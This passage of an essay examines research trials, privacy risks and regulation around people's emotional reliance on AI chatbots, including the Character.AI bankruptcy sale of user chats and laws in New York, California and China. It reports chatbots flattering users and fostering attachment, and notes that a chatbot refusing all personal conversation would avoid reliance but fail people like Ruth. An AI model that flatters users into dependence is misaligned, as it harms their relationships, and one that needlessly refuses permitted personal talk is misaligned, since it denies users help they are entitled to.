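There are several reasons to be cautious about a result this small. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. Those in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group, which may partly explain why 86% of them completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were busy and contented, those who stayed would look lonelier than the group really was. The researchers adjusted for differences in who dropped out and got similar estimates, but no adjustment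 can account for everything. About a fifth of those who finished the two-week condition broke the rules or admitted to using AI, which would tend to make the effect look smaller than it was.

The trial also excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and Owen might have refused. Its results therefore don't show whether people who depend heavily on a chatbot for company would gain more from a break than these participants did or find it very distressing.

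None of the other trials found that people with chatbots withdrew from others, which seems to conflict with this finding, but most of them could hardly have detected such withdrawal. The experiment on flattery compared how much time the sycophantic and neutral groups spent with other people, so any time that both chatbots took away from friends would have cancelled out. The comparison between warm and cold versions has the same limitation. The Replika trial compared ten minutes of chatting with ten minutes of word games. Only Zhao and colleagues removed a habit that people had formed for themselves.

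### Role or behaviour?

The trials of warmth and flattery support testing the system. They assigned people to versions at random, so people's histories and friendships can't explain the differences between groups. A company that makes its chatbot warmer or more flattering can expect its users to become somewhat more attached to it or less satisfied with other people, even if it knows nothing about any of them. Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether flattery affected people more if they had weak social ties or already trusted AI advice, and found no sign that it did. If everyone responds in much the same way, testers have less need to know who the user is.

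That check was not very sensitive, however. Testing whether flattery affects isolated people more than others requires estimating its effect in each group and comparing the two. If half the participants are isolated, each estimate uses half the data, and the difference between them has twice the margin of error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would therefore take four times as many people. The three-week trial had about 340 people in each condition. By the formula given earlier, the smallest overall effect it could reliably detect was about 0.21 standard deviations, and the smallest difference between isolated and other people was about 0.43. (Weekly measurements would improve both figures somewhat.) If flattery had an effect of 0.3 standard deviations on isolated people and 0.1 on everyone else, the trial would probably have missed the difference.

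The student trial and the break from ChatGPT both support judging harm by the role a system plays in someone's life. Sam's replies were better than a human partner's by the usual standards, but they didn't have the same effect. Most of the answers that Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up were presumably ordinary and useful. Any harm those answers did came from conversations with other people that never took place, which a grader can't see.

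Neither trial tested role directly, because the researchers did not assign it. The closest anyone has come is assigning conversation topics. Fang and colleagues detected no effect from this, and Kirk and colleagues found a very small one. But telling people to discuss personal matters with a research chatbot for ten minutes a day doesn't make the chatbot a confidant. Participants know the arrangement will end in a month, and they keep the friends and advisers they already had. It would also be unethical to assign people to depend on a chatbot as Owen does.

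Researchers can assign a role when they have reason to think it will help. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to go on a waiting list. Such a trial can show whether a chatbot works as a treatment, but not whether it would have been better or worse for these people as a friend, because nobody used it as one.

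All the comparisons of chatbots found small effects, and none of the trials lasted longer than about a month. Participants were mostly paid volunteers, who may have little in common with people who seek out a companion at a bad time in their lives. A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. A fall of 0.10 in loneliness could mean everyone improved slightly or one person in ten improved by a full standard deviation, and these would call for quite different responses.

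A better test would first group people by the role a chatbot already plays for them. Researchers could recruit several thousand people who use chatbots for stories, for work or as their main confidant, measure what other company and advice they have, and give a randomly chosen half of each group a less affectionate version for six months. If the change affected people like Ruth as much as people like Owen, testers could worry less about role and concentrate on the system.

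## What does tracking a relationship cost in privacy?

A trial like that would need months of private information about each participant, and a company would need the same about Owen to learn what role its chatbot had come to play in his life. A grader can judge a single reply without knowing who received it, but judging a role requires linking Owen's conversations over weeks or months, and in those conversations he talks about his sister, his boss and his moods.

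Privacy restrictions can rule this out. They are the reason that Sharma and colleagues graded each Claude conversation on its own.

### What a linked history exposes

Companies that offer long-term relationships with a chatbot usually keep extensive records of the conversations. Character.AI's users talk to characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

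Removing names from these records gives less protection than many people expect, as Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, because the details in months of chats can identify the person who wrote them. Suppose that Owen mentions seven facts about himself, such as his line of work and having one sister, and that each is true of one person in ten. If the facts are unrelated to each other, then among 21 million accounts they would fit about

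21,000,000 / 10⁷ = 2.1 people.

Real facts tend to go together, so it might take nine or ten. Owen could easily mention that many in an evening.

Analysing a user's chat history also adds information that the user never wrote down. If a company's software labels Owen "isolated, high dependence", the label may be wrong and he may never see it. Such a label is also much easier to misuse than the messages. Someone would have to read a lot of Owen's chats to learn that he has lost touch with his friends, but could sort a million users by a dependence score in seconds.

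Other people appear in these histories without their consent. The man in Nguyen and colleagues' study who told his companion about his wife's infidelity agreed to donate the conversation, but nobody asked his wife. Ruth's chats also contain her mother's medical news.

A company can also use the same information to make money. If it sees signs that Owen can't stop using its chatbot, it can infer that he is unlikely to cancel his subscription. It can also time notifications for when he feels worst, because he is most likely to answer them then. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements it shows them, though it excluded health and some other sensitive topics from the advertising.

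Courts can demand records too, even ones that users thought they had deleted. In 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have erased, as part of a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. The court lifted the order some months later, but such an order can override a company's promise to delete chats after 30 days.

### The sale of Character.AI

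The clearest example of these risks is the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell nearly everything it owned, including its users' conversations.

The company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information if the business was sold, but users had some reason to think this couldn't happen. The policy also stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." When people asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it described itself as "a safe, confidential space", according to a Justice Department filing that Smalley quotes. The department called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it in July, while already looking for a buyer.

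*Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a news release from Oregon's Department of Justice, reports that the court ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to advise it on users' privacy, and that the government chose Lucy Thompson, a specialist in data privacy. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November the judge was about to overrule the states' objections to the auction rules, although the rules no longer included a clause that would have treated silence as consent.

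On 16 November the company signed a provisional $10 million contract with a buyer called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. Rijo (2026) describes the terms in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The company's promises about users' consent and age checks expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent.

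A week later, 42 attorneys general, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed an objection (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) summarises their case. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Some of the chats were with characters posing as therapists or doctors, and concerned self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data. The Consumer Federation of America was similarly concerned that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

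According to the objection, each chat came with the user's profile, IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. Character.AI presumably created these scores to keep people safe, but in the bankruptcy they became part of what a buyer could acquire. If the company had also scored users for unhealthy dependence, a buyer could have acquired those scores too.

On 30 November, the day before the auction, the minors' chats were still due to be sold, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Two days later, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth over $32 million, and that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Adults' information would move with the platform. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company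 denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner will keep the service running. The buyer belongs to a venture fund run by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Excluding minors is an improvement, but it only works if the company knows which users are minors. A 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth date would presumably be included with the adults unless the company had already worked out their age.

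For adults, it is still unclear what would limit the new owner. Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley in October that the old privacy policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to a change. The attorneys general read the November terms as freeing the buyer from that policy. In its announcement, the company describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but mentions no rule that would hold the buyer to them.

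Deleting every adult's chats before the sale would solve most of this, but it would hurt some of the people it protected. If Ruth's character, the lighthouse keeper's widow, ran on Character.AI, deletion would erase the character's memory of the whole serial. Someone in a romantic relationship with a character might grieve. Saubestre proposes that the company ask users to opt in before their data moves. This would let both kinds of user choose, though people who no longer open the app would probably never answer.

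### Studying conversations without reading them

Companies can learn about large numbers of users without letting staff read anyone's messages. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024.

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out identifying details. If Owen asks how to tell his sister Helen that he won't be at their father's sixtieth in Leeds, the summary might be "user wants help declining a family invitation".
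2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups the ones that are close together.
3. The system discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few different users.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could still identify someone.

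Analysts see only the final descriptions. One description in the study by Sharma and colleagues covers conversations in which Claude wrote people's romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, adding emojis and giving timing advice such as "wait 3-4 hours". Readers can learn quite a lot about this kind of reliance from it without learning anything about who was involved.

The minimum group size is the main privacy protection, but it also hides the most information from analysts. If the minimum were 50 people and only 30 had a particular kind of destructive relationship with the chatbot, analysts would never see it as a separate pattern. The other steps depend on a model to detect private information. It will usually detect a surname, but it may not flag a rare illness and a small town, which together are enough to identify someone.

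In principle, Clio could summarise Owen's whole month instead of one conversation, which would show the role the system plays in his life far better. But a summary of the month would have to mention the lost friends, the sister, and the constant requests for decisions. The more detail it included, the fewer other users' summaries it would resemble, so it would be more likely to identify Owen or to fall into a group too small to keep.

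Clio also limits only what analysts see. The company still holds the original conversations, and a bankruptcy court could still sell them.

### Adding noise to a count

Even a total can reveal private information about one person. Suppose a company reports on Monday that 412 users in Owen's town let the chatbot make their personal decisions. Owen deletes his account that night, and on Tuesday the figure is 411. If his sister knows that only he left, she can infer that he had been letting the chatbot make his personal decisions.

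*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to published figures. It guarantees that any result is almost equally likely whether or not a particular person's data are included. A number called ε (epsilon) limits how much the likelihood can differ, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. For a count of people, the standard method adds noise centred on zero, with a typical size of 1/ε.

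With ε = 0.5, the noise has a typical size of 2 and is within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. The company might publish 415 on Monday and 409 on Tuesday. Including Owen can change the probability of any particular figure by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. If his sister had thought there was a 50% chance that he was among the 412, one published figure could raise her estimate to at most 62%.

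The loss of accuracy is trivial for a count of 412. But a count of 8 could easily be published as anything from 2 to 14, so rare harms are hard to see here too.

Following people over time gives them less privacy, because each new figure that includes Owen reveals a little more about him. By the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so twelve monthly counts at 0.5 would give a total of 6, which is very weak protection. To keep the total at 0.5, the company would have to make the noise twelve times as large, so each count could be off by about 72 instead of 6. The noise would also have to grow if the company counted conversations instead of people, because Owen might account for 30 of them.

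In 2025, researchers at Google introduced Urania, which groups and describes conversations much as Clio does but with a mathematical guarantee of this kind.

A company cannot use differential privacy to learn that Owen needs help, because the method makes the result nearly the same whether or not his data is included. A safeguard that responds to Owen has to do something different because of him. A company could use noisy totals to discover that a new model makes more people ask for permission before acting, and then change the model for everybody. That might be a very good use of the totals, but to treat Owen differently from Ruth, the company would need to know something about each of them.

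### Collecting less

How much personal information tracking requires depends on its design. For research, the simplest alternative to company surveillance is *data donation*, in which people download their own histories and give them to researchers. Donors know the study's purpose and can refuse, but researchers still have to protect the data. Nguyen and colleagues ran language models on their own computers so that no outside company would receive the conversations, and reworded quoted passages to make them harder to trace.

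The main gap in donated chat histories comes from people who decline to share them. In the survey data that Nguyen and colleagues used, nearly half of the respondents did not agree to donate. People who are ashamed of a relationship with a chatbot are probably less likely to share their histories. Donated histories also arrive after the event, so they can improve a future product but come too late to help Owen this week.

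Another option is to analyse conversations on the user's own phone. A small model could scan Owen's messages as he sends them, detect that he asks before every decision, and alert only him. This could suit a safeguard well, because Owen would learn about the habit without the company needing to receive that conclusion.

Tracking the relationship on Owen's phone protects the conclusion about his dependence more than it protects his messages. Most chatbots run on the company's servers, so the company receives every message anyway and has to be trusted to delete it. A phone also can't run the largest models, and it would miss what Owen types on his laptop unless the devices shared their records. Anyone who can unlock the phone could also read a note there about his dependence, so for someone with a controlling partner, the note might be safer on a server.

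A company could also replace the profile with a *short-lived counter*. Software would check each message for one thing, such as a request to make a personal decision, add any it found to a daily tally, and delete each day's tally after two weeks. Owen's counter would show requests on 13 of the last 14 days, and Ruth's perhaps on one. If the company went bankrupt, a buyer would get 14 numbers for each user instead of a year of personal disclosures.

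But a two-week counter can't show that Owen was asking twice a week in May and every day by September. If the software had mistaken lines from Ruth's serial for her own requests, no one could check, because the messages would be gone. The company also has to decide in advance what to count, so it would miss any harm it hadn't thought of.

The least intrusive design is to ask the user directly. Once a month, a chatbot could ask Owen a few optional questions, such as whom he had talked to about a problem lately, and discard his answers after responding to them. This *check-in* could detect displacement, which conversation records seldom reveal. It would fail with people who decline, don't recognise what has changed or would rather not admit it. Owen, for example, may answer cheerfully because he believes he has simply outgrown his friends.

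These designs lose different information, so it makes sense to choose one based on the harm of concern. A company worried about compulsive use could learn a fair amount from a counter. One that wants to know whether its product is replacing people's friends would do better to ask its users, and probably only those who have agreed to it.

### When a guess counts as health data

In the European Union, a company that infers something about Owen's mental health may need his permission, even if the inference is wrong. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans companies from processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless a listed exception applies. For a chatbot company, the most obvious exception is the user's explicit consent. The company's "legitimate interests", a justification that covers much ordinary business use of data, are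 not on the list.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted protections for sensitive data broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that they cover information that reveals something sensitive only indirectly, such as a partner's name that reveals a man's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. In 2024, it decided that online orders for non-prescription medicines are health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else.

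On this reading, a label such as "probably depressed" is almost certainly health data. It is less clear whether a count of how often Owen asks for advice qualifies. A company could point out that no psychiatric manual recognises a disorder of chatbot use, so a reliance score describes a habit rather than an illness. That argument is weaker if the company calculates the score because it thinks a high one signals a problem.

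Consent also has to be specific and freely given. Owen's agreement to chat would not cover being scored for dependence, and the company would have trouble justifying a rule that he must accept scoring to use the app. Another exception allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. An unconscious patient could meet that condition, but a man who can't decide whether to answer a text probably would not.

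The company may also need an exception for the conversations themselves. What Ruth writes about her mother's illness is health data about her mother. Ruth can't consent on her mother's behalf, and the company has no practical way to ask her mother. The GDPR exempts Ruth because she is only talking about her family in private life, but it doesn't exempt the company that stores what she writes.

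## What do companies and laws already do about reliance?

Data protection law limits what a company may find out about Owen. A few companies and legislatures have started to deal with reliance itself. Most of their measures depend on what a user writes, how long a session lasts or how old the user is, and very few depend on the role a chatbot has taken on.

### How OpenAI defines and counts emotional reliance

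One example of worrying use in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a person who shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships with people, their well-being or their obligations. This is close to a definition by role, because it includes what the chatbot has displaced in the person's life. It is hard to apply from conversations alone, because they may not show whether a user lost his friends through his attachment to the chatbot or through a quarrel.

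The company estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. Heightened attachment differs from the pattern in the definition, so the estimate could include someone who is fond of ChatGPT and sees friends every weekend, and miss Owen, whose questions about his sister and his boss contain no affection.

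The figure also covers only one week. If different people show these signs in different weeks, the share over a year is higher. In the Elon survey, about 3% of American adults who use the internet preferred talking to AI over talking to friends or family. That is twenty times OpenAI's figure, though someone can have that preference for years without mentioning it to ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

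### Training and testing the replies

OpenAI responded mainly by training GPT-5, its model at the time, to encourage contact with other people. In the company's example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and ChatGPT replies that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It also says "I can be here anytime", which is almost what o3-mini said in the INTIMA benchmark, and ends with a question that invites the user to keep talking. The reply's effect on reliance probably depends on which part the user remembers.

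The updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules 97% of the time on an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI estimates that the rate of replies that broke its rules fell by about 80% in real use.

These are large improvements in the model's replies, but they don't measure effects on users' lives. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases across the mental health topics they reviewed, so a score of 97% is better evidence that the model follows OpenAI's rules consistently than that the rules are right. OpenAI has since replaced this model several times. It said in 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

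A model that sees one conversation at a time has little chance of noticing that Owen asks for a decision every night. OpenAI has built a partial solution for other dangers, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, performance on safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

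When OpenAI announced the summaries in May 2026, they covered only those two dangers. OpenAI named biology and cyber security as possible extensions but did not mention reliance. It is also easier to record accurately that someone has threatened suicide than that someone has stopped making up his own mind. Even for the acute cases, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

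Anthropic has published evaluations of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of how sycophantic it is. Sycophancy matters for reliance because, in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a flattering chatbot became almost as attractive a source of help as friends and family. In a later study of personal guidance, based on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships. The trial gives some reason to expect this to help users, but Anthropic's figure again measures Claude's replies rather than their effects on users.

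In an outside assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude using accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17. It found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. This behaviour is also a response to the content of the conversation.

A test of replies can also give a useless chatbot a good score. If a chatbot refused to discuss anything personal, nobody would come to rely on it for comfort, but Ruth would lose the ten minutes after each chapter when she talks about her mother. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million programme of research grants, Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful replies.

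### Timers, ages and parents

ChatGPT also reminds people to take a break during long sessions, but how often someone uses it is probably a better sign of reliance than how long each session lasts. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, feeling dependent was much more strongly associated with frequent use than with long sessions. Owen could ask twenty short questions a day without ever seeing a reminder, while Ruth might get one whenever a chapter goes well and her session runs long.

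Other measures depend on who the user is. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and set hours when the teenager can't use it. OpenAI also sends parents safety notifications, and has announced a way for users to choose someone the company will contact if the user may need support. Owen could name his sister, but a notification about distress wouldn't help her learn that he is calmly asking a chatbot whether to answer her texts.

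In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting users' ages, partly from when they are active and how they use ChatGPT over time, and applying extra protections to those it judges to be under 18. The company already analyses habits over weeks or months, but it does so to estimate age, so a lonely 40-year-old whose age it estimates correctly gets no extra protection from this system.

Character.AI went further in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This ended the relationship for teenagers who had come to depend on a character, but it also cut off those who were writing stories with friends. Both groups could switch to a general-purpose assistant immediately.

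### California and New York

| Law | In force | Main provision that bears on reliance | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 companion law | 5 November 2025 | Notice every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human | Time |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Time and age |
| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Warning when a provider finds signs of overdependence | Role, in part |
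| New York, 2026 law on minors | 1 January 2027 | Ban on claims of a relationship, flattery and encouraging isolation | Content and age |
| Illinois, AI therapy law | August 2025 | Ban on offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional | The service on offer |

The two American companion laws already in force differ most in how they define a companion. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, defines one by what the system can do. It covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Many people use ChatGPT for more than that, so the definition probably covers it, whatever OpenAI calls the product.

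New York's older law depends much more on what the maker intended. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. If Owen's chatbot were a work assistant that he had turned into a confidant, the company would have a good argument that the law didn't apply.

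Once a system counts as a companion, neither New York's law nor California's requires much about reliance. Both require a plan for dealing with suicidal users, and New York's requirement is in *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). California adds the break reminder for minors, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the notice that the chatbot isn't human for users of every age. California also requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but it has no similar rule for dependence. The annual reports, which begin on 1 July 2027 according to the legal tracker Digital Policy Alert, will include the number of referrals to crisis services but won't show whether people have become more or less reliant.

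The reminders that a chatbot is artificial assume that users' confusion about this is part of the problem. That may be true for some children. But *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), an opinion article from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, quotes a Reddit user in a relationship with an AI companion who wrote, "I don’t doubt the reality of my relationship with her". Some of the people Lee and colleagues studied moved their companions between companies' platforms, which they could hardly have done without knowing that the companions were artificial.

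### New York's ban for minors

New York's governor signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The exemption for research and technical assistance applies only if the system can't talk about anything else, so a company can no longer avoid the law by changing how it markets a general-purpose assistant.

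The law bans twelve kinds of feature for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest to them that it is human or has human emotions, flatter them, or encourage them to keep secrets or withdraw from people. It may not state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship or "an authority figure role" with them. Companies that offer any of these features to adults must first check that the users are adults, and can't rely only on the users' word. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

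The ban on claimed roles brings this law closer to addressing role than earlier American laws came. But it covers only roles that a chatbot claims, and a system can become someone's main adviser without claiming any. If Owen were 16, a chatbot that answered each of his questions briskly and correctly would comply. If Ruth were 16, a chatbot playing the lighthouse keeper's widow would break the law, which forbids outputs that suggest the chatbot is a human fictional character.

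Another provision bars chatbots from using personal information that a minor gave them more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This should make it harder for a system to build intimacy by recalling what the minor confided last week. But it could also get in the way of measuring reliance, because a literal reading would stop a system from detecting that a teenager has turned down eleven invitations in a row.

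Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of flattery and Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmth give limited support to two of the bans, but neither trial included minors.

According to Levy, a second California law, signed in September 2026, requires chatbot developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. An audit could produce the evidence about reliance that SB 243's reports will lack, if auditors look for it.

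### What China requires companies to detect

China came close to requiring companies to measure dependence in individual users. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), for services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. Article 11 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the product, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction.

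The final Interim Measures, which five government agencies issued in April 2026, leave out the duty to assess dependence. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they came into force on 15 July. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* and the law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translate them into English and Japanese. Three provisions in these translations relate to detection.

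- Article 10 says that providers must have the ability to warn users about the risk of overdependence.
- Article 13 tells them to identify "safety risks faced by users" promptly, while protecting privacy. It goes on to deal with extreme emotions, major financial loss and threats to life, and doesn't mention dependence.
- Article 18 applies when a provider *discovers* that a user shows signs of overdependence or addiction. The provider must then remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that the content comes from an AI.

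A company that never looks for dependence could argue that it has discovered none. A regulator could answer that a company can't warn people about a risk it has no way to detect. The text gives the regulator some support, but it doesn't specify how closely a company must look, what counts as a sign of dependence, or whether the company must assess each user.

The required response is also weak. If the company behind Owen's chatbot found that he could no longer decide anything alone, it would have to tell him that he was talking to an AI, which he already knows.

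Article 18 also requires a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists this among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. In both translations the reminder applies to all users, so it is another timer rather than a response to signs of dependence.

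Article 8 may matter more, because it concerns what the product does to people's lives. In Geopolitechs' translation, it prohibits pandering to users, making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and damaging their relationships with other people. City-Yuwa's translation makes these a causal chain, in which catering to users induces dependence, which then damages their relationships. On that reading, a regulator would have to prove displacement, which researchers have found very difficult. Economic Information Daily's summary uses "or" instead of "and", which would make the rule far easier to break.

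The Measures also forbid providers to make replacing social interaction a goal of the service, or to offer minors virtual relatives or partners. The second rule bans a role outright, but again it is a role that the product offers. Services such as work assistants and question-answering tools fall outside the Measures if they don't involve continuous emotional interaction. It isn't clear whether one user's habits could bring such a service under them. According to Latham & Watkins, fines reach only about $30,000 even when someone's health has suffered, but authorities can order a company to stop providing the service.

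China's exemption and New York's older one both exclude tools for work from the rules. But the best causal evidence of displacement, from the trial by Zhao and colleagues, comes mostly from people who used ChatGPT for productivity.

### When the maker decides what a product is for

Medical-device law depends even more on a product's *intended use*. In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which regulators determine from the maker's labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. American law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration looks first at the maker's claims, but it may also consider a product's design and how the company sells it.

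Two chatbots that give identical replies could therefore fall under different rules. A company that sold one as a treatment for depression would generally need evidence that it was safe and worked, but a company that sold the other as a general-purpose assistant would not, even if far more depressed people confided in it. Anthropic warns that Claude can't replace professional mental health care and isn't meant for diagnosing or treating medical conditions. The warning is useful to users, but it also makes it harder to argue that Claude is a medical device, however many people use it as a therapist.

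The rule makes sense because a maker can test a product for a purpose it has chosen, but not for every purpose its customers might invent. This reasoning is harder to apply to chatbots because some of their unofficial purposes are common and well known to the maker.

Illinois regulates therapy in a similar way. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, but it exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. An app sold as an AI therapist would plainly break the law. A general-purpose assistant that comforts people might fall under the exemption, although the Act doesn't specify whether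 a chatbot counts as self-help material.

The Act is stricter with professionals. They may use AI for scheduling and record-keeping, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. If Owen lived in Illinois, he could probably keep confiding in an ordinary chatbot without supervision, but a licensed counsellor could not offer him a supervised one.

### Should the function decide?

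The Bennett School article proposes regulating AI by the human function it performs. If an AI system offers therapy, its makers should meet the licensing and oversight rules that apply to therapists. If it interacts emotionally with children, its makers should owe the same duty of care as a human caregiver, and if it manipulates someone, the consequences should match those for emotional abuse. This approach is attractive because a company couldn't escape a standard by renaming its product.

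One difficulty is that we don't regulate people purely by function either. The Illinois Act counts reassuring someone in distress as therapeutic communication, but only in "a clinical or professional setting". Without that limit, Ruth's friends would be practising therapy when they asked about her mother. People become subject to a therapist's rules largely by presenting themselves as therapists. If we treated AI systems the same way, the rules for a system would again depend largely on what its maker claims about it.

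A friend comforts only a few people, though, and usually earns nothing from it, while a chatbot company may comfort millions and may profit when they come back. That is a reason to expect more of the company than of a friend, but not necessarily what we expect of a therapist. A therapist's licence depends on training and supervised practice, and a regulator can revoke it. Someone would have to decide what the equivalents are for a model that its maker replaces every few months.

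A chatbot's function can also change during a conversation. When Ruth finishes a chapter and mentions the hospital, for the next ten minutes she is no longer using the chatbot as a toy. To apply the right standard at each moment, the company would have to work out what she was using it for, which would reduce her privacy.

Strict standards may also lead companies to withdraw help. According to the same article, 16,522 people in England had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment. If assistants refused every conversation that resembled therapy, some of those people would lose poor support and get nothing in its place. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted companion chatbots for minors, arguing that the state couldn't prepare young people for a future full of AI by keeping them from using it.

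A more modest rule would hold companies responsible for uses they can reasonably foresee, as product safety law often does. OpenAI could hardly call emotional reliance unforeseeable after publishing an estimate of how many users show signs of it. A company would have to test its assistant as both a confidant and a tool, but it would not have to find out which one it was for Owen. It could still comply by testing only the assistant's replies, unless the law also required it to examine what happened to the people who received them.

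Courts may take up that question first. Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. OpenAI says a court has also combined a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. To decide cases like these, judges and juries may have to examine the role the chatbot had come to play in particular people's lives, using months of their conversations as evidence.

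## Could safeguards adapt to the role a system plays?

A court would read Owen's conversations only after something had gone wrong, but the company could use them earlier to change how its chatbot responds to him. This would be a *role-aware safeguard*, a protection that adapts to evidence of how a person uses a system over time, not only to the content of one message. Researchers have built several detectors that could form part of such a safeguard, but they have hardly begun to test what should happen after a detector finds something.

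### From a signal to a response

Suppose the company behind Owen's chatbot wants to help people who can no longer make decisions alone. Its safeguard might work like this.

1. **Signal.** A daily counter records how often Owen asks the chatbot to make a personal decision.
2. **Threshold.** Nothing happens until Owen has made such requests on at least ten days out of 14, two fortnights running. A bad week before a job interview wouldn't be enough.
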